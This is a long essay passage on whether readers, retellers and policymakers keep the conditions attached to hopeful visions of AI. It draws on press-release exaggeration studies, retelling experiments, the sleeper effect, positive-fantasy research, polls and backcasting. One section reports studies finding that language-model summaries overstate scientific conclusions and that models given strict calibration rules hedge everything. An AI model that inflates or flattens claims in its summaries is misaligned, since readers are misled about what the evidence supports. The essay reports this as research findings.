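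By 2026 the initiative had become a large, fairly ordinary research programme. Government support since 2001 totalled nearly $47 billion, including the 2026 request, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President’s 2026 Budget* (2026). The supplement lists projects such as anti-fog coatings for spacesuit helmets, gentler ways to deliver cancer drugs and more efficient chips for AI. Molecular manufacturing in Drexler's sense is not among the programme's main aims, and there is still no desktop nanofactory.

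The early economic forecasts are harder to judge. In the 2000s science managers predicted a world market for nanotechnology goods of $1 trillion by 2015. The National Academies' *Securing U.S. Nanotechnology Leadership Through Renewed and Expanded Infrastructure* (2025) reports that private nanotechnology companies earned nearly $1 trillion from 2002 to 2022, or roughly $50 billion a year, about a twentieth of the forecast. The two figures measure different things, because a forecast of "goods" can count the whole price of a phone that contains a nanoscale chip, while the later figure counts the revenue of specialised companies. An advocate could make either figure look like a success or a failure by choosing the definition afterwards.

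The government's spending on risk is easier to track because the initiative reports "responsible development" as a separate category. This category covers effects on health, safety and the environment, as well as ethical and social questions.

| Budget year | Whole initiative | Responsible development | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, actual | $2,248 million | $53.9 million | 2.4% |
| 2025, estimated | $2,122 million | $49.1 million | 2.3% |
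| 2026, requested | $1,449 million | $15.5 million | 1.1% |

The 2026 figures are the president's request, which Congress can change. The request would cut the initiative's funding by about a third from the year before, and its funding for responsible development by more than two-thirds. The share for the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, which studies dangers to workers, would fall from $8 million to zero. Some of this research may no longer be needed, since scientists know far more about common nanomaterials than they did in 2005. But new materials keep arriving, and a programme that promises revolutions in industry would spend about one dollar in 93 on what could go wrong.

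A bill introduced in the Senate on 8 January 2026, mainly to renew support for quantum research, would end the National Nanotechnology Program 180 days after becoming law. According to a section summary of the Senate Commerce Committee's *National Quantum Initiative Reauthorization Act of 2026* (2026), the White House science office would have to wind the programme down in an orderly way and transfer its responsibilities "as appropriate". In 2025, the National Academies had recommended that Congress instead renew the programme, rename it National Nanotechnology Infrastructure, and focus it on laboratories and instruments.

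## Do readers remember the conditions?

People who repeated Drexler's and Amodei's claims left out Drexler's warnings and Amodei's "if". People who read the originals might remember the conditions better. A reader of *Machines of Loving Grace* sees "if everything goes right" in the opening paragraphs, but a month later might not connect it with the 150-year lifespan.

Nobody appears to have tested whether readers of a hopeful account of a future with AI remember what that future depends on. The nearest studies used other kinds of text and didn't test this. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) compared reading packets that described AI systems in human or non-human terms, and included a "Doomsday" packet to check that a single reading session could change people's views at all. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts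 each read a randomly chosen passage, such as one from Bill Joy's essay, so that researchers could compare their reactions to different arguments for AI safety.

The other evidence is indirect and comes mostly from health news, economic forecasts and short persuasive messages. Much of it concerns caveats. Writers use a caveat such as "more research is needed" to limit how far readers trust a claim, whereas they use a condition to state what has to happen before a promise can come true. People can forget either, but someone who forgets a condition may also forget that there is work to do.

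### From the laboratory to the newspaper

Scientists often blame journalists for exaggerating. *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) examined 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011 to find out where exaggeration starts. It compared each release with its journal article and with the resulting news stories, 668 in all. A release or story counted as exaggerated if it went further than the article. The study ranked causal claims by strength, from "might increase cancer risk" to "can increase" to "increases", so a change much like Amodei's from "could" to "will" would have counted as exaggeration.

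| Type of exaggeration | Share of press releases | Share of news stories when the release exaggerated | Share of news stories when it didn't | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More direct advice | 40% | 58% | 17% | 6.5 |
| Stronger causal claims | 33% | 81% | 18% | 20 |
| Conclusions about people from research on animals or cells | 36% | 86% | 10% | 56 |

The odds ratio compares the two columns before it. For causal claims, the odds that a news story exaggerated were 81 to 19 (about 4.3) when the press release had exaggerated and 18 to 82 (about 0.22) when it hadn't, which gives an odds ratio of roughly 20. Much of the exaggeration was therefore already in the press releases. This doesn't prove that the releases caused the stories to exaggerate, because an exciting result might lead a press officer and a journalist to exaggerate independently.

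In *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (2016), Sumner and colleagues examined 996 press releases from universities and journals, along with 1,250 news stories. The odds that a story contained a caveat were more than nine times as high when the release had one, and journalists were no less likely to cover releases with caveats.

Some of the same researchers then ran a randomised trial, reported in *Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019). Nine British press offices sent them 312 releases just before publication. For some releases, chosen at random, the researchers suggested adding a sentence about what the study could show, for example that an observational study couldn't establish that wine had caused cancer. For others, they suggested matching the strength of the headline and main claims to the evidence. Some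 releases got both suggestions, and a control group got only a harmless synonym. Press officers could reject any suggestion.

The sentence about cause and effect appeared in 15% of news items from the groups meant to get it and 10% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But this comparison was weak, because some control releases already had such a sentence and press officers accepted only 66 of the 111 that the researchers suggested. When Adams and colleagues sorted the releases by whether they contained the sentence, it appeared in 20% of news items from releases that had it and 0% from those that didn't. This comparison isn't randomised, but most journalists probably got the sentence from the releases. Neither comparison gave clear evidence that cautious releases got less coverage.

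Even in the more favourable comparison, four out of five news items left the sentence out. An advocate therefore can't rely on journalists to repeat a condition, though they are much less likely to mention one that the advocate leaves out. Applying this finding from health research to AI is a fairly large step. Anyone can check a press release against the journal article behind it, but an essay about the future has no such baseline, and its author is often the person with the most to gain from a strong claim.

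Criticism may make press releases more careful. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* found overstated causal claims in 28% of releases in 2014 and 13% in 2015, the year after Sumner and colleagues published their first results. The samples were small enough for chance to explain much of the fall. Some evidence also suggests that journalists make science sound less certain than it is. Poynter, a journalism institute, reported on a computer analysis of hundreds of thousands of articles and papers, which found that reporters often understated findings, for instance by writing "roughly" instead of giving exact numbers. A reporter can understate a finding and still leave out a condition, so the two results are compatible.

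### What readers notice

Science writers may leave caveats out because they expect readers to find them confusing or dull. Bott, Bratton and colleagues (2019) report in *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest* that only 62 of 428 British health press releases from 2011 contained a suitable caveat about cause and effect. In their first experiment, 164 people each read nine short science stories online. After each story, half rated how confident the researchers seemed and half rated how interesting the story was, on a scale from 0 to 100.

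A closing sentence about the need for more research lowered the confidence rating by about 14 points (0.90 standard deviations), and adding a specific reason lowered it by about 19 (1.18 standard deviations). Both effects are large, but interest changed by less than half a point. In a mock newsroom, journalism students also judged press releases with caveats to be as newsworthy as those without.

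Bott and colleagues then tested caveats that made no sense. One story about testosterone and empathy ended with "One caveat to the findings" followed by an irrelevant detail about a part of the brain. This still lowered perceived confidence by about 6 points, so readers were reacting partly to the word "caveat" itself. Someone who reads Altman's "(and good governance)" might likewise become a little more cautious without being able to name one thing a government should do.

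The participants gave their ratings immediately after each story, and the caveat was the last thing they had read. The experiments are good evidence that readers notice caveats, but they don't test how long the effect lasts.

### Passing it on

Most people who hear about a hopeful essay will hear about it secondhand. Graeber, Noy and Roth (2025), in *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information*, studied how people pass on information in online experiments with more than 5,000 participants. One group listened to forecasts about house prices in an American city and a retailer's revenue, then recorded their own versions for other people. The forecasts varied in whether they predicted a rise or a fall, and in whether the speaker sounded well informed or was hesitant and cited poor evidence.

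The tellers had an incentive to be faithful, since one in ten could win $20 and their chances were better if their message changed listeners' beliefs by about as much as the original did. Their retellings still lost much of the information. Switching from a low forecast to a high one moved beliefs about what the speaker had predicted by 1.37 standard deviations among people who heard the originals, but by only 0.88 among people who heard a retelling, a loss of about a third. The effect of switching from an unreliable speaker to a reliable one fell from 1.18 to 0.12, a loss of about nine-tenths.

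Lack of space doesn't explain this. The longest tenth of the retellings were about as long as the originals, but fewer than 30% of them mentioned reliability. When the researchers asked afterwards, the tellers could still report how reliable the forecast had been, and they thought this was as important to pass on as the forecast itself. It just hadn't come to mind while they were talking. In a further experiment, tellers saw a reminder on the recording screen to communicate both the forecast and its reliability, and the difference between the two losses vanished.

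Graeber and colleagues also looked at a large collection of everyday British conversations. People who asked for information almost never asked how reliable it was. Speakers' phrases about reliability, such as "maybe" and "I'm quite sure", were about 40% more alike than their phrases for claims, and similar phrases are harder to tell apart in memory. If the same holds for conditions, "if we get this AI stuff right" should be easy to forget, and Buterin's plan for machines that need weekly signatures from three international bodies should be easier to remember. But after Davos, the short, vague condition was the one journalists could quote, so a writer may need a condition that is both short and unusual.

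The results apply only partly to AI. A condition such as "governments must inspect large data centres" has content of its own, like the forecasts, as well as indicating reliability, so people might lose less than nine-tenths of it. Retelling also made unreliable forecasts seem more reliable and reliable ones less so, until listeners treated them much the same, but it didn't make forecasts more believable on average. If the same happens to essays about AI, retelling will make careless promises more credible and careful ones less credible.

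Graeber and colleagues tested one retelling, but gossip and news can pass through many. If every retelling lost the same share, two would leave about 41% of the claim and 1% of the information about its reliability. This is only an illustration, because the second teller starts with a shorter message and might find it easier to repeat in full. One real case of a longer chain is the "4% rule" for spending retirement savings. It began in a 1994 paper whose author warned that his data were unrepresentative, and he was later surprised by how fast people dropped the warning. Another is the 2002 American intelligence report on weapons in Iraq. According to a RAND study, officials dropped several of its qualifiers when they turned it into an executive summary.

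### When the reason for doubt fades

During the Second World War, psychologists showed American soldiers an army propaganda film. The film's effect on their opinions was larger after nine weeks than after five days. One explanation is that soldiers at first discounted the film because they distrusted its source, and later remembered the message without connecting it to the source. Psychologists call this delayed increase the sleeper effect, and they call the reason for doubt a discounting cue.

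If conditions fade in the same way, readers could remember a careful essay as a booster's essay, but the evidence for the sleeper effect is mixed. *In Search of Reliable Persuasion Effects* (Pratkanis, Leippe and colleagues, 1988) described it as "notoriously difficult to obtain or to replicate". *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion* (Kumkale and Albarracín, 2004) combined 72 sets of data, most from experiments on university students. On average, people who had received a reason to doubt the message became more persuaded over time by 0.08 standard deviations. People who had received no message changed by the same amount, so there was no general sleeper effect in the strict sense.

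Meanwhile, messages from a trustworthy source lost 0.21 standard deviations. The gap between trusted and distrusted messages therefore narrowed over time, much as the gap between reliable and unreliable forecasts did in retelling.

The effect was larger, at 0.25, when the reason for doubt came after the message and people were able and motivated to think about what they read. That would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The change is small, but these readers are the most likely to finish a long essay about AI. When the reason for doubt came first, Kumkale and Albarracín found no such increase, perhaps because what people learn first stays in memory longer.

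This offers some support for putting conditions at the beginning, as Amodei did in 2024. Altman put his two steps near the end. But an early condition doesn't help someone who sees only a quotation from the middle, so a writer has to consider separately what readers will remember and what others will quote.

These experiments differ greatly from a hopeful essay. In 71% of the data sets, people had reason to doubt the message because its source was not credible, and in another 15% because a note disowned it. Readers should reject a message they learn is false, but they should remember a conditional promise together with its condition. Only two data sets had reservations in the text itself, where an essayist would put a condition. Persuasion fell by 0.09 for a message about finding oil and rose by 0.24 for one about life expectancy in cities, but both estimates were so uncertain that the true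 change could have been in either direction.

Readers can also keep relying on a claim after it has been corrected. Bott and colleagues describe experiments in which people read that gas cylinders in a closet had caused a fire, and then that the closet had been empty. Many still mentioned the cylinders when asked about the cause. Similarly, a reader who reaches a condition in the last paragraph of an article has to revise an impression they have already formed.

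Reminders might help here too. In a 1953 experiment that Kumkale and Albarracín included, persuasion fell by 0.21 over time when researchers reminded people of the dubious source just before the final test, and rose by 0.11 when they didn't, though neither change was clearly different from zero. Outside an experiment, people may never get a reminder. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, a study of warning labels on fake news, concluded that the labels help only briefly and noted that a friend might later send someone the same article without its label. Readers who find "Paretotopia" on its own web page are in a similar position.

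### Does imagining a future make it seem likelier?

A reader might remember a condition and still become too hopeful. In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 American presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than the others did. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but the two groups predicted similar season records. Carroll also asked some students to explain the outcome, which made no further difference. He concluded that events seem more likely when they are easier to imagine.

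Koehler's *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) reviewed studies of this kind and proposed a different explanation. To imagine or explain an outcome, people temporarily assume it is true and check how well it fits what they know. Meanwhile, they look for different evidence and pay less attention to the alternatives. This makes them more confident in the outcome, and some of that added confidence remains afterwards. Koehler thought any task that makes people treat a hypothesis as true would be enough to raise their confidence in it.

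The Future of Life Institute's contest was such a task, and Koehler's account predicts that entrants finished more confident in a good outcome than they started. Yass's remark that he now had a possible solution to the geopolitical problem fits this prediction. Vassar fits it less well, since he built a detailed hopeful world and still thought survival in such a world extremely unlikely. Nobody recorded either man's estimate beforehand, so these cases are weak evidence.

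Imagining an outcome can make its conditions seem more likely to be met, while forgetting a condition removes it from the calculation. In the earlier example, the chance of a good outcome was 0.42, but a reader who forgets condition C puts it at 0.9. A reader who remembers C, but has just spent an hour imagining a world where people met it, might raise the chance of C from 0.4 to 0.6 and put the chance of a good outcome at 0.58. Repeating the condition would help the first reader more than the second, who needs reasons to think it might not be met.

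There are two reasons to expect a weaker effect from an essay or story about AI. Carroll's students did the imagining themselves, while readers have most of it done for them. The students also imagined familiar events, such as elections and football seasons, and could picture a Carter victory without wondering whether it was possible.

A recent experiment on climate change points in the opposite direction. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) tested personalised letters from a future person or a future child on 1,654 people. Compared with a control group, readers of the letters felt more positive about a future in which society acts on climate change and more negative about one in which it doesn't, but they also thought the good future was less likely. Perhaps the letters made them think about how much people would have to do, which would mean they had taken in the condition. They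 may also have found the letters depressing. Because the analysis was exploratory, the finding mainly shows that a vivid account of the future doesn't always make a good outcome seem more likely.

### Summaries by machine

Many people now ask a chatbot for a summary instead of reading a long essay. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten language models with the original scientific texts, looking for conclusions broader than the originals supported. A summary might say that a drug works when the researchers had written only that it worked in the patients they studied. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B overgeneralised in 26% to 73% of cases. Most models did this even when prompted to be accurate, and newer models tended to do worse than older ones.

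Results in *Generics in science communication* (2026) were less uniform. Language models rated unqualified scientific statements more highly than both laypeople and experts did. ChatGPT-5 preferred such statements for reporting science, while people clearly disliked them. The researchers suggested that models may overuse unqualified statements because they overrate the statements' credibility.

The results in *SciZoom* (2026) seem more reassuring, though they leave room for dropped conditions. Fewer than 0.4% of very short machine summaries contradicted the fuller version, and over 89% followed from it. Up to about a tenth did neither, and a summary with a missing condition would belong in that group. For example, "AI will cure cancer" is consistent with "AI will cure cancer if people make it safe" but doesn't follow from it.

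Models can also be too careful. When *CalBrief* (2026), a small test with 16 sets of papers and 96 conclusions, gave models explicit rules for matching their claims to the evidence, they became systematically overcautious. Most of the problem came from asking them to choose among four levels of strength, and it shrank when the researchers merged these into two. A model summarizing an essay about AI might similarly hedge everything equally, so that a reader can't tell the important condition from a routine "may".

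These studies used scientific papers, where the usual mistake is to extend a result to too many people or situations. The researchers didn't ask a model to summarise an essay like Amodei's and check whether "if everything goes right" was still there. The studies also appeared before the newest models of late 2026. A researcher could fill this gap in an afternoon by generating a hundred summaries of the same essay and counting the conditions that remain.

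### An experiment that would settle it

Testing human readers would take longer but wouldn't be difficult. Researchers could write three versions of a hopeful account of 2045, each about 1,500 words long. The first would include a condition once, near the beginning, the second would repeat it beside each major benefit, and the third would omit it. Researchers would add neutral details to keep the versions equally long, so that a difference in length couldn't explain the results.

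The condition should be something readers wouldn't guess, such as an international agency that inspects every large data centre by 2030. "AI has to be safe" wouldn't work, because many people would give that answer without having read it. The group that never saw the condition shows how much guessing remains. If 10% of that group name the agency and 45% of a group that saw the condition do, the text accounts for only 35 of those 45 percentage points.

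Half of each group would answer questions immediately and the other half three weeks later. They should be different people, because the first test would remind anyone who took both. Everyone would answer in the same order:

1. Describe the future you read about, as you would to a friend.
2. How likely is a future as good as this one?
3. What, if anything, had to happen first?
4. How likely is it that this agency will exist? How likely is the good future if it does, and if it doesn't?

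The order of the questions matters because the last ones give the condition away. If readers leave the agency out of their first answer, the third question shows whether they remember it. Those who name it only then remember it but wouldn't pass it on, like the tellers in the forecasting experiments, while those who still can't name it have forgotten it or never took it in. The immediate test would help to show which of these happened.

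The second and fourth questions would measure Nordmann's foreshortening directly. Let $p$ be a person's answer to the second question and $m$ the overall chance implied by their three answers to the fourth. Then

$$F=\frac{p-m}{P(\text{good}\mid C)-m}$$

is 0 for someone who gives the condition its full weight and 1 for someone who ignores it. With the figures from the earlier example, $m$ is 0.42 and the chance of a good outcome given C is 0.9. A person who answers 0.66 to the second question scores 0.5, halfway to forgetting the "if". The score becomes unstable when a person thinks the condition makes little difference, so researchers would have to set those answers aside.

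Suppose that after three weeks 40% of people remember a condition they read once, and 50% remember one they read beside every benefit. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the researchers would need about 385 people to finish in each of the six groups, or roughly 2,300 in total. They would have to recruit more than that, since some people won't come back for the follow-up.

Researchers could also ask all participants how interesting they found the account. Amodei thought a heavily qualified vision contributes less to discussion than a concrete one. Bott and colleagues found that one caveat at the end of a short story does not reduce readers' interest, but nobody knows whether the same is true of ten caveats.

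## Does a hopeful picture make people act or relax?

Amodei described AI's benefits partly because he thought people need something to fight for. Anthony Aguirre made a fuller version of this argument in 2022, when he introduced the worldbuilding contest on the Future of Life Institute podcast. He said that people who choose long-term goals live very differently from people who just go through the motions, and that much the same is true of societies. He thought societies had lately been setting fewer goals and letting capitalism and technology carry them along, which he called "a very disempowered way to look at the world".

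Aguirre compared society to a parent. Parents imagine every terrible thing that could happen to their children, which is how they keep them away from cars. But a parent who imagined only dangers would miss opportunities and never weigh risks against benefits. Aguirre didn't expect anyone to live in the worlds that contestants invented, but he thought people would probably get closer to a good future by aiming at one than by aiming at nothing.

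Critics of utopias predict the opposite, that a vivid picture of a good future removes the urge to work for it. Ruth Levitas, who studies utopian thought, argued in 1990 that an ideal society can lead people to criticise or change the one they live in, but can also compensate them for that society's faults by offering an escape. *Utopia and Ideology in Cultural Dynamics*, a review of the psychology, concludes that both can happen.

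The two predictions are partly about different aspects of motivation, which psychologists call direction and energy. Aguirre was mostly talking about direction, because people who don't know what world they want can't tell what to do now, while the critics are talking about energy. A picture of the future could make people clearer about what to do but less motivated to do it.

### Imagining success

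The psychologist Gabriele Oettingen has studied how imagining a good future affects people's energy since the early 1990s. In one of her studies, students with a crush wrote down how they imagined things might go. The more positive their fantasies were, the less likely the students were to start a relationship with that person in the next five months. She found similar patterns among people who were looking for work, recovering from hip surgery or trying to lose weight. These studies can't rule out that people with poor prospects console themselves with pleasant fantasies.

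Kappes and Oettingen (2011), in *Positive fantasies about idealized futures sap energy*, therefore assigned fantasies to American students at random.

| What students imagined | Comparison | Students | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wearing beautiful high heels and being admired | Doubting that the shoes were so wonderful | 164 | Blood pressure fell by 1.7 mmHg, against a rise of 0.2 |
| Winning a $200 essay prize | The prize being uncertain and things going badly | 50 | Energy of 2.18 out of 5, against 2.75 |
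| A perfect week ahead | Any thoughts about the week ahead | 40 | Energy of 2.27 out of 5, against 3.00 |
| A good grade or a drink of water | The same fantasies when another need was more pressing | 80 | Blood pressure fell more when the fantasy matched the need |

The researchers used systolic blood pressure as a sign of energy because it rises when people prepare for effort. In the second and third experiments, students rated how excited, enthusiastic and active they felt.

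All four results point the same way, but they are fairly weak evidence. Kappes and Oettingen called the effect of the shoe fantasy "rather small", and several differences only just reached statistical significance. A week after the third experiment, students who had imagined a perfect week rated the actual week 5.74 on average, against 6.57 for the others. The second figure is odd, because the scale stopped at 7 and the standard deviation was 1.26. Nearly all of those 23 students must have rated their week almost perfect, while one or two rated it very low. There may be a mistake in the scale or the figures.

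In a 1996 experiment by Spencer and Norem, people who pictured perfect dart throws scored lower than people who pictured missing the target and correcting their mistakes.

### The goal, then the obstacle

Oettingen's remedy is a technique called mental contrasting. As *Effects of mental contrasting on sleep and associations with stress* explains, a person names an important, feasible wish, vividly imagines the best outcome, then identifies and imagines the main inner obstacle. Researchers often add an if-then plan, which *Mind wandering via mental contrasting as a tool for behavior change* describes as linking a specific situation to an action. Someone who wants more sleep might decide, "If I reach for my phone in bed, I will put it in the kitchen."

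*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Mental Contrasting With Implementation Intentions* (Wang, Wang and Gai, 2021) combined 21 studies of the two techniques used together, with 15,907 participants. The combination improved people's success in reaching their goals by 0.34 standard deviations, enough to move an average person to about the 63rd percentile. The effect was 0.47 when an experimenter worked with the participants but 0.28 when they worked from documents, which is closer to reading an essay. Wang and colleagues also found signs that studies with disappointing results had gone unpublished, so the true effects may be smaller. These studies also can't show how much of the benefit came from mental contrasting and how much from implementation intentions.

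Mental contrasting resembles a conditional picture of the future because both include the goal and the obstacles to it. An unconditional picture is more like the fantasies in the 2011 experiments. Kappes and Oettingen defined a positive fantasy as an idealised picture in which people hardly question whether they can reach the goal and don't imagine setbacks or effort. A fantasy doesn't have to be unrealistic to fit this definition, so the Foresight scenario "Paretotopia", which has no obstacles, fits it whether or not it comes true. Amodei's passage on poverty is closer to mental contrasting, because a warning comes straight after the growth target.

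The resemblance is imperfect because mental contrasting deals with obstacles inside the person doing it. A reader can put a phone in the kitchen but can't personally stop a shipment of chips to China. The technique fits better when the writer addresses people who can meet the condition, as Buterin did when he asked engineers to build defences. His soft pause even has the form of an if-then plan, linking specific warning signs to a cut in computing power.

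Mental contrasting doesn't motivate everyone equally. *Turning Fantasies About Positive and Negative Futures into Self-Improvement Goals* (Oettingen, Janetzke and colleagues, 2005) found that it ties people's commitment closely to how likely they think they are to succeed. This is useful in private life, because someone who sees that a wish is hopeless can choose a better one, but nobody can swap the safe development of AI for an easier goal. If conditional essays work the same way, they will energise readers who think people can meet the conditions and may discourage readers who don't. Amodei's remark that the triumph of liberal democracy is "perhaps not even likely" could have either effect.

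### Imagining a better society

People may respond differently when they imagine a whole society rather than something for themselves, such as shoes or an essay prize. In one experiment in *Functions of Utopia* (2018), some of 201 Americans described their ideal society before answering questions about the one they lived in. They were less satisfied with their society than a control group and more willing to act to change it, averaging 4.76 against 4.34 on a seven-point scale that covered volunteering, donating, talking to friends about change and similar actions. They were no more inclined to escape into daydreams. Imagining a good outcome seemed to motivate them, whereas it had the opposite effect on the students who imagined winning a prize.

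In a further experiment with 197 people, some described only an ideal society, some described it and then their present one, and some described the two in reverse order. The people who did the mental contrasting were no readier to act than those who described only the ideal, although, according to the paper's abstract, the benefits of utopian thinking come from mental contrasting. The researchers suggested that anyone who thinks about an ideal society automatically compares it with the real one.

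The order in which people described the present and the ideal society affected their readiness to act. Those who described the present first were no readier to act than people who hadn't thought about an ideal society at all. This finding is awkward for essayists, because the research on memory gives some support to putting conditions first. A writer could state the condition briefly at the start, describe the good future, and then return to the obstacles in detail.

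These experiments measured participants' stated intentions a few minutes after the writing task. The participants had also invented their own utopias, so they presumably liked them, whereas readers of an essay about AI encounter someone else's.

### A green city and a city of robots

In *Greens or space invaders*, Fernando, O'Brien and colleagues asked people to imagine a ready-made utopia instead. One group imagined a clean city with sustainable technology, where people look after nature and there is just enough for everyone. Another imagined a rich city where computers and robots "fulfil almost every possible human need and desire". The second description would fit many hopeful accounts of life after AGI.

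In the first experiment, with 124 people, neither city increased people's average motivation to change society. But those who liked the green city more were more motivated, and more likely to give part of a $1 bonus to the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation. Liking the robot city had no such association. In the second experiment, with 288 people, those who imagined the green city were more willing to act for the environment than the robot group or a control group.

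The second test was a poor way to judge the robot scenario, since nobody would expect robots to inspire environmental petitions. The first experiment included a more general measure of willingness to change society, which partly answers this objection, but that experiment was small.

The second experiment also suggests a reason for the difference. People were more likely to think that ordinary citizens could help bring about the green city than the robot city. Fernando and colleagues point to earlier research in which people expected technology to keep advancing if things went on as they were, and to the fact that most people can't take part in developing it. Expecting the robot city to arrive by itself is close to what Romer called complacent optimism. If this explanation is right, a hopeful account of AI needs to state a condition and give readers something to do. "Democracies must control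 chip exports" is a usable condition, but it gives most readers little to do beyond voting and writing to their representatives.

Faith in technology may also weaken concern about the climate. Fernando and colleagues cite several studies in which people with more faith in science tended to have less environmentally friendly attitudes, though the faith may not be the cause. For people who are already campaigning, hope might instead reduce exhaustion. *What could be?* describes a study by Bird and colleagues in which utopian thinking left supporters of climate justice less exhausted but didn't change their collective action. That could still help a movement that has to last for decades if fewer of its members gave up.

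### Good news about AI

A more direct test used AI as the technical fix. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed short texts to a representative sample of 2,142 Americans. Some read that AI saves energy, some read that it uses enormous amounts, and a control group read neither. Everyone then answered questions on scales from −100 to 100.

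| Measure | Control group | Change after good news | Change after bad news |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that AI helps the environment | 8.5 | +20.5 | −29.4 |
| Support for more environmental regulation of AI companies | 41.7 | −4.2 | +5.4 |
| Support for subsidising AI-controlled heating and cooling | not given here | +15.4 | −6.3 |

Brodeur and colleagues report in their abstract that positive messages lowered support for regulation. But when they combined the good news from scientists with the good news from journalists, the fall was small enough to be due to chance. Only the journalists' version had a statistically significant effect, lowering support by 6 points. Even if the combined estimate is right, support would have dropped only from about 42 to 37, which is still clearly in favour of regulation.

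The good news increased support for subsidies much more than it increased opposition to rules, so its main effect was to make people readier to back the technology. Some of the increase in support may have come from the wording, because the good news and the subsidy were both about saving energy in buildings, while the bad news was about AI in general. The experiment tested only environmental rules, and people might respond differently to good news about medicine and rules against dangerous AI.

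### A public that is already worried

A hopeful picture can make people complacent only if it persuades them that things are going well, and most Americans start out far from believing that about AI. In February 2026, 63% of adults said that AI was advancing too quickly and 2% said too slowly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). A midyear YouGov poll (2026) found that majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans also said it was advancing too quickly.

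In June, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 37% felt both equally, and only 9% were more excited. Support for rules is just as widespread. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), likely voters preferred banning more powerful AI to having no regulation by 63% to 17%. This suggests that few would choose Andreessen's position, but it doesn't mean that 63% want a ban, because the institute is an advocacy group and offered no option in between.

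Complacency about AI is therefore unlikely to be the main problem among the general public. But worried people don't always act. They may think that nothing they do will matter, the fatalism that worried Duettmann. A picture of a good future could help if it included something for them to do. The experiment on order gives some reason to doubt this, since people who already worry about AI have started with the problem, and that order failed. But the experiment involved only a few minutes of writing, so its result may not apply to people who have worried for years.

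Warnings have moved people to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) credits films such as *The Day After* (nuclear war), *An Inconvenient Truth* (the climate) and *Blackfish* (captive killer whales) with drawing public attention to an issue and mobilising people. None of its examples is a hopeful picture of the future. But the list was meant to support an argument about communicating risk, so hopeful films were unlikely to appear on it.

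### The people who decide

The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 49% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area and only 21% supported them. But national policy depends more directly on officials, and the pace of development on investors. Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, recount that Republican leaders twice tried and failed to attach a measure blocking state AI laws to bills that Congress had to pass. President Trump then ordered officials, including the AI investor David Sacks, to propose a "minimally burdensome" national framework. Andreessen Horowitz soon published its own proposal for Congress.

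Investors who believe that AI will bring abundance don't relax. They fund companies and data centres. If they are complacent, it is about safety, which they can neglect while working hard on everything else. An experiment that measured only their energy wouldn't detect this, so Aguirre's point about direction applies to them more than Oettingen's about energy. An unconditional picture encourages them to build faster, while a conditional one could also show them what to fund first, such as safety research or Buterin's defences.

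None of these experiments tested investors or officials. The participants were mostly students and people who answer online surveys. The nearest evidence comes from *Positive Thinking About the Future in Newspaper Reports and Presidential Addresses*, a computer analysis of *USA Today*'s economy pages during the financial crisis by Sevincer, Wagner and colleagues (2014). They reported that the more positively a week's articles described the future, the more the Dow Jones share index fell over the next week and month. They found a similar pattern for presidents' inaugural addresses since the New Deal, though there have been only about 20 of those. The optimistic articles may not have caused the falls, since journalists may have written them after brief rallies that were about to end anyway.

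Voters could still force officials to take notice. In the AI Policy Institute poll, 74% of respondents expected AI to become a more important political issue. But a voter who wants stricter rules can choose a candidate for other reasons, such as taxes or healthcare. Officials who know this have less reason to give up a hopeful picture that most of the public doesn't share.

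## Can backcasting keep the conditions in view?

Backcasting means choosing a desired future and working backwards to the steps it requires. The conditions fill most of a backcast, because once the writer has described the future, the rest of the text explains how people got there, whereas a hopeful essay may give the conditions only a few sentences among many pages of benefits. Backcasting also follows the order that worked better in the utopia experiments, with the good society first and the present second.

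The American physicist Amory Lovins used backcasting before it had a name. Energy planners in the 1970s forecast how much electricity people would want, then worked out how many power stations to build. *Energy Strategy* (1976), an article in *Foreign Affairs*, described two paths for the United States over about fifty years. The "hard path" continued the growth in demand and met it with large coal and nuclear plants. The "soft path" led to an efficient economy that ran almost entirely on renewable energy, and Lovins discussed what people would have to do to get there. He thought the country had to choose, because each path would use up money and political effort that the other needed.

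Those fifty years are now over. Total American energy use ended up far closer to the soft path than to the hard one, but fossil fuels still supply about four-fifths of it, whereas Lovins's soft path had them almost gone by now. Admirers and critics can both cite this outcome, but it doesn't show how much the article influenced events, because expensive oil and the decline of heavy industry also held down demand.

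The Canadian researcher John Robinson named the method in *Energy Backcasting* (1982) and extended it beyond energy in *Futures Under Glass* (1990). He wanted to know whether a desirable future was physically possible and which policies would lead to it, rather than how likely it was. One step was to list the exogenous variables, which the policies under study don't control. kokotajlod wanted entrants in the worldbuilding contest to separate these variables from the things policies do control. In a backcast about AI, the difficulty of alignment belongs among the exogenous variables.

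In *Essence of Backcasting* (1996), the Swedish researcher Karl Dreborg wrote that the approach is most useful when a problem is complex, needs major change, and is partly caused by existing trends. Markets should also be unable to solve it because the costs fall on other people, and the time horizon should be long enough for deliberate choice. AI safety fits all of these conditions well except the last. Lovins had fifty years, whereas the critics who persuaded Buterin to add a brake expected superintelligence in six. Six years leaves time for perhaps one or two rounds of legislation.

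### Several futures or one

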